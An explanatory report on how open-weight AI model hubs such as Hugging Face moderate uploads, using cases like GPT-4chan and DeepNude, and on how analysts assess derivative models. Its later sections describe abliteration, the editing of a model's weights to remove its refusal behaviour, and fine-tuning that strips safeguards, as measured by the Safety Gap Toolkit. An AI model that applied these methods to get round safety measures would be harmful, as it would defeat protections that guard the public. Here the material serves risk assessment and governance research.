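# Who Analyses Open-Weight AI Models? The Governance of Model Hubs

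## Open-weight models, the hubs that host them and the groups that could check them

A model hub is a website where people publish AI models for others to find, download and build on. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than 3 million. Anyone with an account can upload a model, and some uploaded models are dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. For example, a company can use a model that is good at finding security holes to repair its own software, but a criminal can use the same model to break into that software. Who examines such a model when it is uploaded depends partly on what the hub can see and control, which differs between a file in storage and a program running on the hub's own computers.

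### Weights, base models and derivatives

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. The software that runs a model is fairly short and freely available, but the weights cost money to produce, and they determine how the model behaves. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or let the public download them, which makes the model open-weight. Many writers call such models "open source", though strictly speaking that term also requires publishing the training code and at least a good account of the data. Many developers who release weights publish neither.

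The file for a model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, is about 54 gigabytes and fits on a cheap external drive. People routinely compress such models by rounding each weight to four bits, which brings the file under 14 gigabytes with some loss of quality.

The developer's original release is the base model, and a derivative is anything others make by changing, merging or compressing it. The most common change is fine-tuning, which means continuing the base model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, so individuals often do it. Gorwa and Veale (2024), two scholars of platform regulation, report in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a Brazilian PhD student had uploaded one of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023, a fine-tuned version of a Facebook speech-recognition model.

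Some derivatives are not complete models. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns a correction to them. Suppose one layer of the base model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA expresses the correction as the product of two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), so the adapted layer is W + BA. The uploader needs to publish only B and A, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. The published file does nothing without the base model, so anyone who wants to know its effect has to fetch the base model and combine the two.

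Developers usually train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Abliterated models, which often come up in arguments about hubs, are derivatives that somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse. The usual method needs no retraining. Somebody runs the model on a batch of requests it refuses and a batch it accepts, compares the internal activity in the two cases, and finds a direction in that activity associated with refusing. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity along that direction, which leaves most of its other abilities intact.

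Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A company can change or withdraw a model on its own servers overnight for every customer, but a downloaded copy works without any connection to the hub or the developer. Deleting a model's page on a hub ends downloads from that page. Existing copies still run, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name, put it on a different hub or send it directly to another computer. In November 2023, Gorwa and Veale already listed a peer-to-peer service, Shoggoth Systems, among the places to get models. It had no content policy, and they listed its jurisdiction as unknown.

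### What a hub does

Model hubs grew out of the central sites where programmers have shared code since the late 1990s. Gorwa and Veale call hubs "model marketplaces" and say their defining feature is that third parties can upload models. The image generator Midjourney is not a hub by that definition, because its users can send requests to the company's model but cannot easily upload their own.

A model hub's basic service is storage. Each model gets a repository, a folder holding the weights, the settings needed to load them, some documentation and a record of changes. On Hugging Face, each model also gets a small public forum where users ask for help and sometimes complain.

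Hubs help people find a model among millions of others by offering search and ranking models by measures such as downloads, likes or recent popularity. A hub can therefore limit a model's reach without deleting it, because a model that drops out of the rankings remains available to anyone who has its address but reaches fewer people who are only browsing. Hugging Face also publishes a free code library, Transformers, that lets a programmer download a model from the hub and run it in a few lines of code. Gorwa and Veale cite a figure of more than 4 million downloads of that library a month in 2023. Many programs fetch their models from the hub automatically, so removing a model can break software whose makers never visited the model's page.

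The main document in a repository is the model card, which describes how the model was made, what it is for and where it falls short. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, later joined Hugging Face, which built the format into its site. The uploader writes the card, which is a useful account of what they intended and are willing to disclose, but no independent party has to check it.

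Visitors may have to log in, accept terms of use or wait for approval before they can download a gated model. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to gate a model and whether to approve requests automatically or review each one. Gating can discourage casual downloads and leave a record of who requested access, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing the weights with anyone else.

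### Storing a file and running an app

Many hubs also run models on computers that they own or rent. Hugging Face lets users build a Space, an app hosted on the site that runs a model in the browser, and charges by the hour for the hardware. It also sells a service that puts a model online in minutes for a company's own programs to query. Fortune (2026) describes this business as paid hosting and notes that Hugging Face uses Nvidia's chips for it. "Hosting" can mean either storing a file that others download or supplying the machine that runs a model, and a hub has very different powers in each case.

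When a hub runs a model, every request and answer passes through its computers, so it can in principle log the traffic, filter it, limit how much one person sends, or switch the app off for everybody. If the hub only stores the file, it can count downloads and perhaps see which accounts made them, but it cannot see what people then ask the model on their own machines. Using a Space also takes less skill, since a visitor only types into a box, while someone who downloads a large model needs suitable hardware and some idea of how to use it.

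In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, a forum notorious for far-right hate. He ran the resulting model as a chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off. He then put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face. According to Gorwa and Veale, visitors could download the file with one click or try the model in a "playground" on the site. One graduate student who tried it with harmless tweets as prompts got a racial slur in one trial and a conspiracy theory about Jews in another.

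Three days after the upload, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, proposed a compromise: the file could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the playground and one-click deployment. Hugging Face would have continued to store the model but stopped running it, on the reasoning that the danger lay largely in easy access for people without technical skill. The company had no content policy at the time that covered such a case. After more discussion, its staff blocked access to the model completely. Neither measure could have affected Kilcher's own chatbot, which had finished posting before most people knew the model existed.

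Hubs differ in how much they run the models they host. The table gives part of a comparison that Gorwa and Veale made in November 2023, and some entries may well have changed since. The table includes Replicate, a Californian start-up whose main business is running open models in the cloud, and Kaggle Models, which belongs to Google.

| Hub | Can users upload models? | Can users run models through the site? | Can outside programs query them? | Content policy? |
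|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Civitai | Yes | Yes, through partners | No | Yes |
| Replicate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kaggle Models | Yes, by a form | No | No | Yes |
| Shoggoth Systems | Yes | No | No | No |

Civitai's entry suggests a case in between, where a button on a hub's page can send the visitor's request to another company's computers. The hub can remove the button, but the other company handles the traffic.

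### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot maker and later became a general hub for machine learning. Gorwa and Veale report that it hosted more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced the sale, gave totals of more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 18 million users. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of the chips that train and run AI models.

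Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Hugging Face had been worth about $4.5 billion in 2023, when Nvidia was one of several large technology firms investing in it. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

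Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises made with the deal, lists three from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, users will still upload and download the models they choose, and the site will keep supporting rival chipmakers. Huang personally added that nobody would have to use Nvidia's computers to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it. The promise about uploads presumably means choice within Hugging Face's existing content rules, since taken literally it would leave no room for them. In the same filing, Nvidia warns investors that governments might restrict open models, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026).

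The sale has not closed. On 6 December 2026 the presenter in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026) still described it as in process. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree. Delangue said the plan did not change when Huang left as chief executive in November or when he returned on 1 December. The US Justice Department is asking how the purchase would affect competition, particularly whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would own the company that sets and enforces the rules for its uploads.

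### GitHub, Civitai and ModelScope

GitHub, which opened in 2008 and has belonged to Microsoft since 2018, is the main site where programmers store and share software. Hosting models is a sideline for GitHub, but it often holds the code that people use to alter or run models whose weights are stored on another hub.

Civitai is a US site for image generation. Its users upload fine-tuned versions of image models such as Stable Diffusion, often as LoRA files that add one style, character or person to a base model. Gorwa and Veale describe it as younger and less mature than the other two. They say that its users are mostly amateurs and that it has a persistent problem with people using its models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

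Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, launched ModelScope in 2022. It offers much the same services as Hugging Face, including storage, documentation and browser demos, mainly to developers in China. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models on both hubs. EconoTimes reported that one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, reached first place in Hugging Face's ranking of most-liked models in September 2026. A model on both hubs is subject to two legal systems, and removing it from one hub does not remove the copy on the other.

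### Who could examine a model

Three groups can check what people upload. Hub staff, especially the trust-and-safety team, write and enforce the rules on what users may upload. Regulators apply the law to hubs and, in some places, to model developers. Outside researchers at universities, non-profit organisations, security companies and elsewhere download models and test them.

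## What makes a hosted model objectionable: its content, its purpose, its use or its abilities

Before hub staff, regulators or researchers can judge a model, they have to decide what would make it objectionable. A moderator on a photo-sharing site can usually judge a picture by looking at it, but a file of weights can't be checked that way. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model also both contains content, some of which may be illegal to distribute, and is a tool that people can use in ways its maker never planned. They base this on public records up to November 2023, mainly platform policies and the forum threads where staff explained their decisions. Those records are good evidence of the reasons companies gave, but weaker evidence of any pressure behind them.

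### Content inside a model

Training can leave parts of documents in a model's weights, which researchers call memorisation. To test for it, they give a language model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original text. Gorwa and Veale cite a finding that GPT-J, the model Kilcher turned into GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. To run this test, a hub would need the training data, which many developers do not publish.

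A model can also produce material that was never in its training data in that form. A voice model can imitate a politician singing words he never spoke, and a language model can assemble a biography from facts scattered over many pages. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction. A LoRA file for a real person's face contains no photographs, yet with the right base model it produces new pictures of that person. Searching the training data for forbidden material cannot rule this out, because the material may not exist until the model generates it.

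The legal argument about memorised material is that if anyone can easily extract an illegal picture from a model, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the picture. UK law on child sexual abuse images already comes close to this. It covers "pseudo-photographs", meaning computer-made images that look like photographs, and data "capable of conversion into" an indecent one. That wording suits ordinary image files, which are also just numbers until software turns them into pictures. Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that it would cover a generative model in some conditions.

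They leave open when a model becomes legally equivalent to an image it could produce. This might happen when somebody supplies the model with a prompt that yields the image, when working prompts circulate in public, or as soon as the model has the latent ability to produce it. A test based on latent ability could cover many models that people use for ordinary illustration, because a general image generator can produce an enormous number of pictures, while an image file converts into only one.

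UK counter-terrorism law is broader still, since it covers information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing" an act of terrorism. Gorwa and Veale think a language model able to rephrase the gist of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a manual that includes instructions for explosives, would probably be covered. Under laws like these, assessing a model's content requires assessing its abilities.

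### Intended use, realised misuse and potential use

A hub that judges a model as a tool can consider what its maker meant it for, what people have done with it, or what people could do with it. Gorwa and Veale compare these grounds to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. Liability based on knowledge arises when someone knows of a harm and fails to act, while strict liability applies whatever someone intended or knew. The comparison is loose, partly because the intent belongs to the uploader and the knowledge to the hub, and partly because a hub that acts on potential use may act before any harm has happened.

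Intended use is the easiest to check, because a moderator can read the model's title, card, file names and advertising in a few minutes. Sometimes these make the purpose obvious. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* examined LoRA files of celebrities and found that most had names or descriptions linking them to pornographic image generators called "BigLust" and "ReallyBigLust". But an uploader who expects a moderator to read the page can choose a less revealing name. Gorwa and Veale describe Civitai users who trained models to respond to coded words, so that the listing did not reveal whose likeness the models reproduced.

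A hub needs evidence that somebody did harm and that the model was involved before it can act on realised misuse. If the hub only stores the file, that evidence has to come from victims, police, journalists or other users. Misuse of a Space is easier to notice. In no-mad's *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face staff member told the owner of a Space that several people had reported the material visitors were uploading to it. The staff member accepted that the owner might not control how people used the Space, but still asked for guardrails. When the objection is to realised misuse, an innocent purpose is no defence once the owner knows about it.

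Judging a model by its potential use takes the most work, because somebody has to find out what the model can do, how likely people are to use it harmfully and how bad the result would be. Claims about abilities can also be wrong. In October 2020, for example, the US record industry's trade body asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, on the ground that it circumvented copyright protection. GitHub removed it, took legal advice and restored it. By Gorwa and Veale's account, the argument that prevailed was that the program used the same general web technology as YouTube and did not circumvent any protection. A complaint about a model's abilities needs the same sort of technical analysis, and it is harder to work out what a model can do than to read a program's code.

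### A disputed purpose: GPT-4chan

People disagreed about the purpose of GPT-4chan from the day Kilcher released it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, called it a model "explicitly designed to produce harmful content". Kilcher replied that, as its designer, he objected. Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient (2022), looked for evidence in the project's public chat channel. He found an early plan to write a paper about whether 4chan users could tell the bot from a person, signs that the team expected an angry reaction from AI ethics researchers, and no written discussion of possible harm. These findings suggest carelessness and a taste for provocation more than a wish to hurt anybody. The model card warned that the output would probably be hateful and advised against deploying the model without strict limits, so a moderator who read only the card would have seen a research model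 with sensible warnings.

The bot's 30,000 posts were an actual use of the model, and most people would call it misuse, but Kilcher ran the bot himself. In *Decision to Post*, a thread that a user named KCramer opened on the model's page, Kilcher argued that the experiment had nothing to do with the hub. He asked critics to name a concrete harm that came from making the model available and would have been impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. Nobody did. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and The Gradient treats that number as proof that most of the downloaders were not researchers. The number makes this plausible but does not show what anyone did with the model.

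Delangue first offered to keep the file online because of its research value. One reason he gave in the same thread was that GPT-4chan beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. As The Gradient points out, all of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of that test, so a model that has partly forgotten what it learned will guess more randomly and score higher. On the version with written answers, an irrelevant reply can count as truthful. One of the reasons for keeping the model was therefore a result that meant very little, and noticing this took some technical knowledge.

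The staff rushed out a gating feature and tried that before blocking access to the model. When Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, asked what he could do to restore access, they explained that they had weighed open research against the spread of sexism, racism and similar content "that directly hurts people". They accepted that researchers had an interest in the model, but could find no licence or gate that would keep everyone else from using it. They were judging the model by its potential use. The bot had shown that the danger was real, but the block was meant to stop other people from doing the same thing.

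A model's name can also mislead. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, another Hugging Face user presented two newer models trained on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023. Their training data excluded the "politically incorrect" board, which the first model was trained on. A moderator who judged by name would treat the old and new models alike, but finding out whether they behave alike would require running them.

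### A licence as the reason: the singing Xi Jinping

In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated the voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. It disabled, for example, a model called XiJinPing_Singing and a Space called WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4, named after the cartoon bear that people use to mock him. Both relied on so-vits-svc, free software that converts a recording of singing into another person's voice. The software's terms of use prohibit "religious and political activities".

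In *Ethical issue(s)*, the thread about the model, a moderator quoted that clause and added that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. After a user complained in arcadiaaa123's *Legal issue(s)* about the Space, the moderator disabled it for the same reasons. Yet 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that singing models of Joe Biden stayed online. An objection to impersonation would apply equally to Biden, so the complaint probably explains the different treatment.

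Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the complaint came from the software's makers, a government or somebody else. More evidence has since come out. The change history of Hugging Face's *takedown-notices*, a public log of removal requests, now includes the note "from author of so-vits-svc", and the complainant in arcadiaaaaa's *Legal issue(s)* claimed to be one of the authors. This evidence makes a licence dispute more likely than a direct government request, but does not rule out political motives.

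The three grounds fit this case badly. The model's card on Hugging Face, written in Chinese, allowed use only for learning and forbade songs insulting Xi, because its maker lived in China and might get into trouble. The stated purpose was therefore harmless and even followed the licence. The foreseeable use was political satire, which many countries protect. The objection to the models rested on a condition that a software author had attached to one component, and Hugging Face lets uploaders attach almost any licence. Enforcing such conditions can turn a stranger's preferences into the hub's rules. In 2021, GitHub had received requests under Chinese law to remove similar Xi voice models. It apparently declined to remove them worldwide, since many stayed accessible from Europe.

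### Similar abilities, different treatment: GitHub's cases

In March 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Security researchers commonly publish such proof-of-concept code once the maker has released a fix, so that others can study the flaw and test their own systems. Hacking groups were already exploiting the same flaws on a large scale. Judged by its purpose, the code was ordinary research, but its potential use in the following weeks was very dangerous because many servers still lacked the fix.

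Security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub and the flaws were in a Microsoft product. They could also point out that GitHub hosts Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits that professional testers use every day, including the EternalBlue exploit used in the WannaCry ransomware attack. GitHub then drafted a rule against malware "in support of ongoing and active attacks", and after consultation narrowed it to cases where attackers use GitHub's servers to deliver malware. Under the final rule, dangerous code can generally stay up, and GitHub acts on specific uses it can observe.

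DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes and worked only on women. Its creator withdrew it after a public outcry, but others reconstructed the model and put copies on GitHub. GitHub disabled the copies after users reported them. Staff cited the rule against posting sexually obscene content, although the copies contained only software and no pornography. At the time, GitHub had no rule that clearly distinguished an image from a program for making images.

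GitHub treated faceswap differently. The tool puts one person's face onto another in a video, and can be used for satire, film effects or fake pornography. Its makers wrote that it was "not for creating inappropriate content". Gorwa and Veale note that some contributors used anonymous second accounts, even though programmers on GitHub want credit for popular work, and conclude that these contributors knew how people would use the tool. GitHub apparently restricted downloads to logged-in users in 2018 and lifted the restriction in 2019. The tool was still online in late 2023, by which time more than 45,000 users had marked it as a favourite.

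DeepNude and faceswap can both make sexual images of people without their consent, but DeepNude had no other evident purpose, while faceswap had several. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* now makes roughly this distinction. It prohibits projects that "are designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" making such images, and GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. This gives tools with broad uses some protection, but it also benefits makers who write a careful disclaimer.

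### A model with nothing on its card

Suppose someone abliterates an open-weight model, removing its refusals, and uploads it under a dull name. The card lists the base model, the file size and the licence, and recommends the model for general use. Nobody has reported any misuse. People remove refusals for many reasons, and refusals also get in the way of novelists, doctors and security testers, so a moderator can't infer bad intent from the removal alone. What the model could be used for depends mostly on its base. A derivative of a strong coding model might be a serious danger, while one whose base can barely write a working program will be little help to a hacker. The card doesn't establish how dangerous the model is, so somebody has to test it.

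| Case | Evident purpose | Known misuse | What people could do with it | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Disputed | By its developer; none shown from a downloaded copy | Automate hate speech | Gated it, then blocked it |
| Xi Jinping singing model | Learning only, by its card | None shown, apart from the alleged licence breach | Satire, impersonation | Disabled it |
| Exchange exploit code | Security research | Hackers were exploiting the same flaws | Break into unpatched servers | Removed it |
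| DeepNude copies | Fake nudes of women | Not needed for the decision | Fake nudes of women | Removed those that users reported |
| faceswap | Face-swapping in general | Contributors expected it | Satire, film effects, fake pornography | Briefly required a login |
| Abliterated model (hypothetical) | None harmful stated | None | Depends on the base model | – |

A hub that judged models only by their purpose would remove the DeepNude copies and keep nearly everything else, including the abliterated model. Judging by known misuse would justify acting on GPT-4chan or the exploit code, but only after somebody had used them to do harm, and the hub would leave the hypothetical model alone until it learned of a victim. A hub that removed everything with a harmful potential use would remove everything in the table, along with Metasploit and most strong general-purpose models. In practice, judging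 potential use means deciding how much danger is too much and what benefits could outweigh it. Gorwa and Veale regard intended use as the easiest ground for a trust-and-safety team to apply, and think the other two require foresight, monitoring or skill in weighing evidence about a model's effects.

### How Hugging Face's rules combine the grounds

Hugging Face at first ran its hub without public rules. Its first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, barred misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything "at our sole discretion". Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, traces the content guidelines of August 2022 to the GPT-4chan affair. Those guidelines set fairly clear rules for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets they offered only a public discussion, with no stated standard. In June 2023 the company put everything under one policy.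 In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face named consent as a core value and said the risks of AI systems call for "in-depth analysis", even more than those of static content.

The company also said it would pay attention to a model's origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. This list omits the model's abilities, so it offers little guidance on a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused.

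The current rules mix all the grounds, sometimes within one sentence. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the wording below between May and August 2026. The wording comes from its *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* and *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

| Wording | Ground |
|---|---|
| "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" | Intended use |
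| "used for harassment, bullying" (of sexual content) | Realised misuse |
| "harms individuals or groups" | Realised misuse, or potential use on a broad reading |
| "promoting discrimination or hate speech" | Intended use or realised misuse |
| "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" | Intended use, though the ability to generate code also matters |
| "could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material" | Potential use |
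| "created without explicit consent" (of sexual content) | Origin |
| "glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation" | The content itself |

Some of this wording fits a picture or a comment much better than a model. A post can promote hatred, for example, but GPT-4chan produced hateful text only when somebody ran it, and its model card warned people about the output. The rule on malicious code is also hard to apply to models. Any strong coding model can write malware if given the right prompt, so if the rule covered every model with that ability, Hugging Face would have to delete some of its most popular models. The word "attempts" suggests that the rule covers only models built to produce malicious code, and the company presumably reads it that way.

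The clause on child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material is the clearest example of a rule based on potential use. It requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" before they upload. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, announced in November 2025 that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance (eSafety, 2025). The clause closely follows the Australian requirement, which eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) describes as a duty to have policies that require users to take such steps. eSafety says the clause binds all account holders, and its wording does not limit it to Australian users, although ConductAtlas labels it a rule for them.

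This is milder than strict liability, because an uploader who took reasonable precautions has complied even if someone later misuses the model. The clause covers only those two kinds of material, so it would not apply to an abliterated model that was dangerous because it was good at breaking into computers.

The rules leave much to discretion for such a model. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, Hugging Face's policy defines restricted content as "clear violations", which are "subject to immediate action". A model with a neutral card and no reported victims is hardly a clear violation. ConductAtlas also reports that another clause lets Hugging Face moderate material outside the listed categories as machine learning advances, but does not define the criteria. Hugging Face could therefore remove the model because of its abilities, and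 the uploader would have no published standard for disputing the decision.

### The objection that a model is only a tool

After Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one user wrote in ykilcher's thread that "a model is a tool" and compared it to a knife, which can hurt people, protect them or cut bread. On this view, the person who misuses a model is responsible, and a hub that removes it punishes everyone else, including researchers. Kilcher's demand for a concrete harm implies a related argument about marginal risk, that removing GPT-4chan achieves little if people could do the same damage with GPT-J.

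The comparison with a knife is a fair argument mainly against removing models for their potential use. It doesn't answer the objection to DeepNude, a tool whose purpose was to undress women without their consent. Many countries also ban some tools, such as flick knives, while allowing others, such as kitchen knives. Gorwa and Veale note that the riskiest dual-use goods, such as nuclear components and certain chemicals, usually come from regulated industries, whereas anyone with an account can upload a model. A model can also act on a scale that no knife can, as when Kilcher's bot wrote about 15,000 posts in a single day.

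Kilcher's argument about marginal risk is harder to answer. The Gradient replies that GPT-4chan came already tuned to produce hate speech, which saved would-be abusers work, and compares his request for proof of harm to publishing a malware toolkit and calling it safe because no attack has happened yet. The first point is sound, although Kilcher had not released the code that ran his bot, and nobody measured how much work the model saved. The malware comparison is weaker than it looks, because security professionals defend the publication of Metasploit, a toolkit of that kind, on the grounds that testers use it to find weak systems and get them fixed. GPT-4chan had a similar possible benefit, because researchers can use generated hate speech to train software that detects it. But research teams had already done such work without releasing a model trained to write hate speech, and Kilcher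 could have asked researchers to email him for a copy, as he did with the logs of his bot's conversations.

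## What it takes to analyse an open-weight model

Suppose a hub asks an analyst to assess the abliterated model with the dull name and the neutral model card. She has to find out which model it came from, measure what it can do, check how much more it could do after further changes, and estimate what it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. New tools can make an old model more dangerous, so she may have to repeat some of this work a few months later.

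### Identifying the base model

Knowing which base model a derivative came from saves the analyst the most work. A derivative usually keeps most of its base's abilities, so if somebody has tested the base thoroughly, she can concentrate on what the uploader changed. She can't test a LoRA file at all without its base.

Model cards often leave out information that an analyst needs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters of the models had some safety-specific content. But developers rarely disclosed in any standard form which other models had shaped theirs, for example by writing its training data or grading its answers during training. A small model trained on a larger model's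 answers may have abilities that nobody would expect from its stated base. Many of the safety statements were also generic warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no test that an outsider could repeat. More popular models were not noticeably better documented, as downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. Counting keywords is a crude measure of quality, but a better measure probably wouldn't change the conclusion that the cards omit important information.

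If the card is blank or false, the files still contain evidence of the model's origin. The settings list the number and size of its layers, which usually narrows the search to a few families. The analyst can then compare weights, because fine-tuning tends to change them only slightly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical tests for whether developers trained two models independently, and says that testing one pair takes few resources. These methods work less well on models that were merged from several parents, trained on another model's answers, or uploaded by someone who deliberately hid their origin. Tracing every derivative on a hub takes much more work than identifying one.

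### Measuring dangerous abilities

Testers of language models commonly use fixed questions, which measure expert knowledge, and agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, used both on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the biological content filter switched off. The model beat every human expert's score on the fixed questions. Its results on the agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive. Fixed questions cost little to run and anyone can repeat them exactly, but a model that correctly answers a question about laboratory technique may still be poor at guiding a beginner through the work. Agentic tasks are closer to what a criminal would want from a model, but they cost more and their results are more open to dispute.

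Hacking ability is easier to measure directly, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI tracks such models, includes a report of 29 October 2026 on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model produced working exploits from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker could use the same ability to decide which fixes to ship first, so the result shows that the model is capable, but not whether anyone should restrict it.

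Some biological models work on genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. They need different tests because they don't hold conversations, so analysts can't assess them by counting refusals. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, propose BioRiskEval, a framework that measures how well a model represents viral sequences, predicts the effects of mutations and predicts virulence. The framework tests whether developers' measures to limit a model's dangerous abilities are robust.

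### Why tests of the released version understate the danger

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can test roughly the product its customers will use, including its refusals, content filters and account bans. With an open-weight model, the version the developer tested may soon be only one of many in use. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the content filter, which is a separate program, and change the weights to remove the refusals.

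Refusal tests measure how often a model declines requests it ought to decline. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, this rate differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 open and closed models from ten developers. The rate is useful evidence of what a customer can get out of a closed model, but for an open-weight model it mostly describes how the model behaves before anyone modifies it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, calls this the "one key flaw" of such tests.

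Changing the default takes little effort. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed techniques meant to protect open-weight models. Casper and colleagues found that designers of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, while outside teams have broken the best defences within several hundred training steps. Designers presumably test against the attacks they had in mind. Even a defence that lasts for thousands of steps may take only minutes of computing to break, at a cost of tens of dollars. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident.

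MacCarthy (2026) objects in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can remove the safety features of closed models too. Some companies do let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite were done that way. But the company can inspect the customer's training data, watch what the altered model does and close the account. The objection is a better reason to test closed models more thoroughly than to test open ones less. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results with and without safeguards, however they release their models.

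### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In July 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI released free software for measuring how much dangerous ability a model's safeguards conceal. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, start from a simple idea: a model is dangerous to the extent that it both knows the answer and is willing to give it. They therefore multiply two numbers,

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance,

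and define the safety gap as this product after somebody has removed the safeguards, minus the product before.

To measure accuracy, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, but they test knowledge close to what an attacker would need. The software also checks the probability the model assigns to each option, so it gets an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests with the help of one AI model and used another to judge whether each reply complied. The software then removes the model's tendency to refuse, either by brief fine-tuning or by the editing method behind abliterated models, and repeats the tests.

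They tried this on two then-current families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with as many as 95%.

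With those round figures, the largest model goes from 0.85 × 0.05, about 0.04, to 0.85 × 0.95, about 0.81. The smallest would go from 0.03 to 0.52 if it became equally compliant. The two models look almost equally safe before the change, and most of the difference between them appears only afterwards. A test with the safeguards on would therefore miss what a hub most needs to know about a large model.

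Removing refusals by fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the drop was smaller for the larger models. The editing method caused almost no loss. An analyst therefore can't assume that an uploader who removed a model's refusals also damaged its other abilities.

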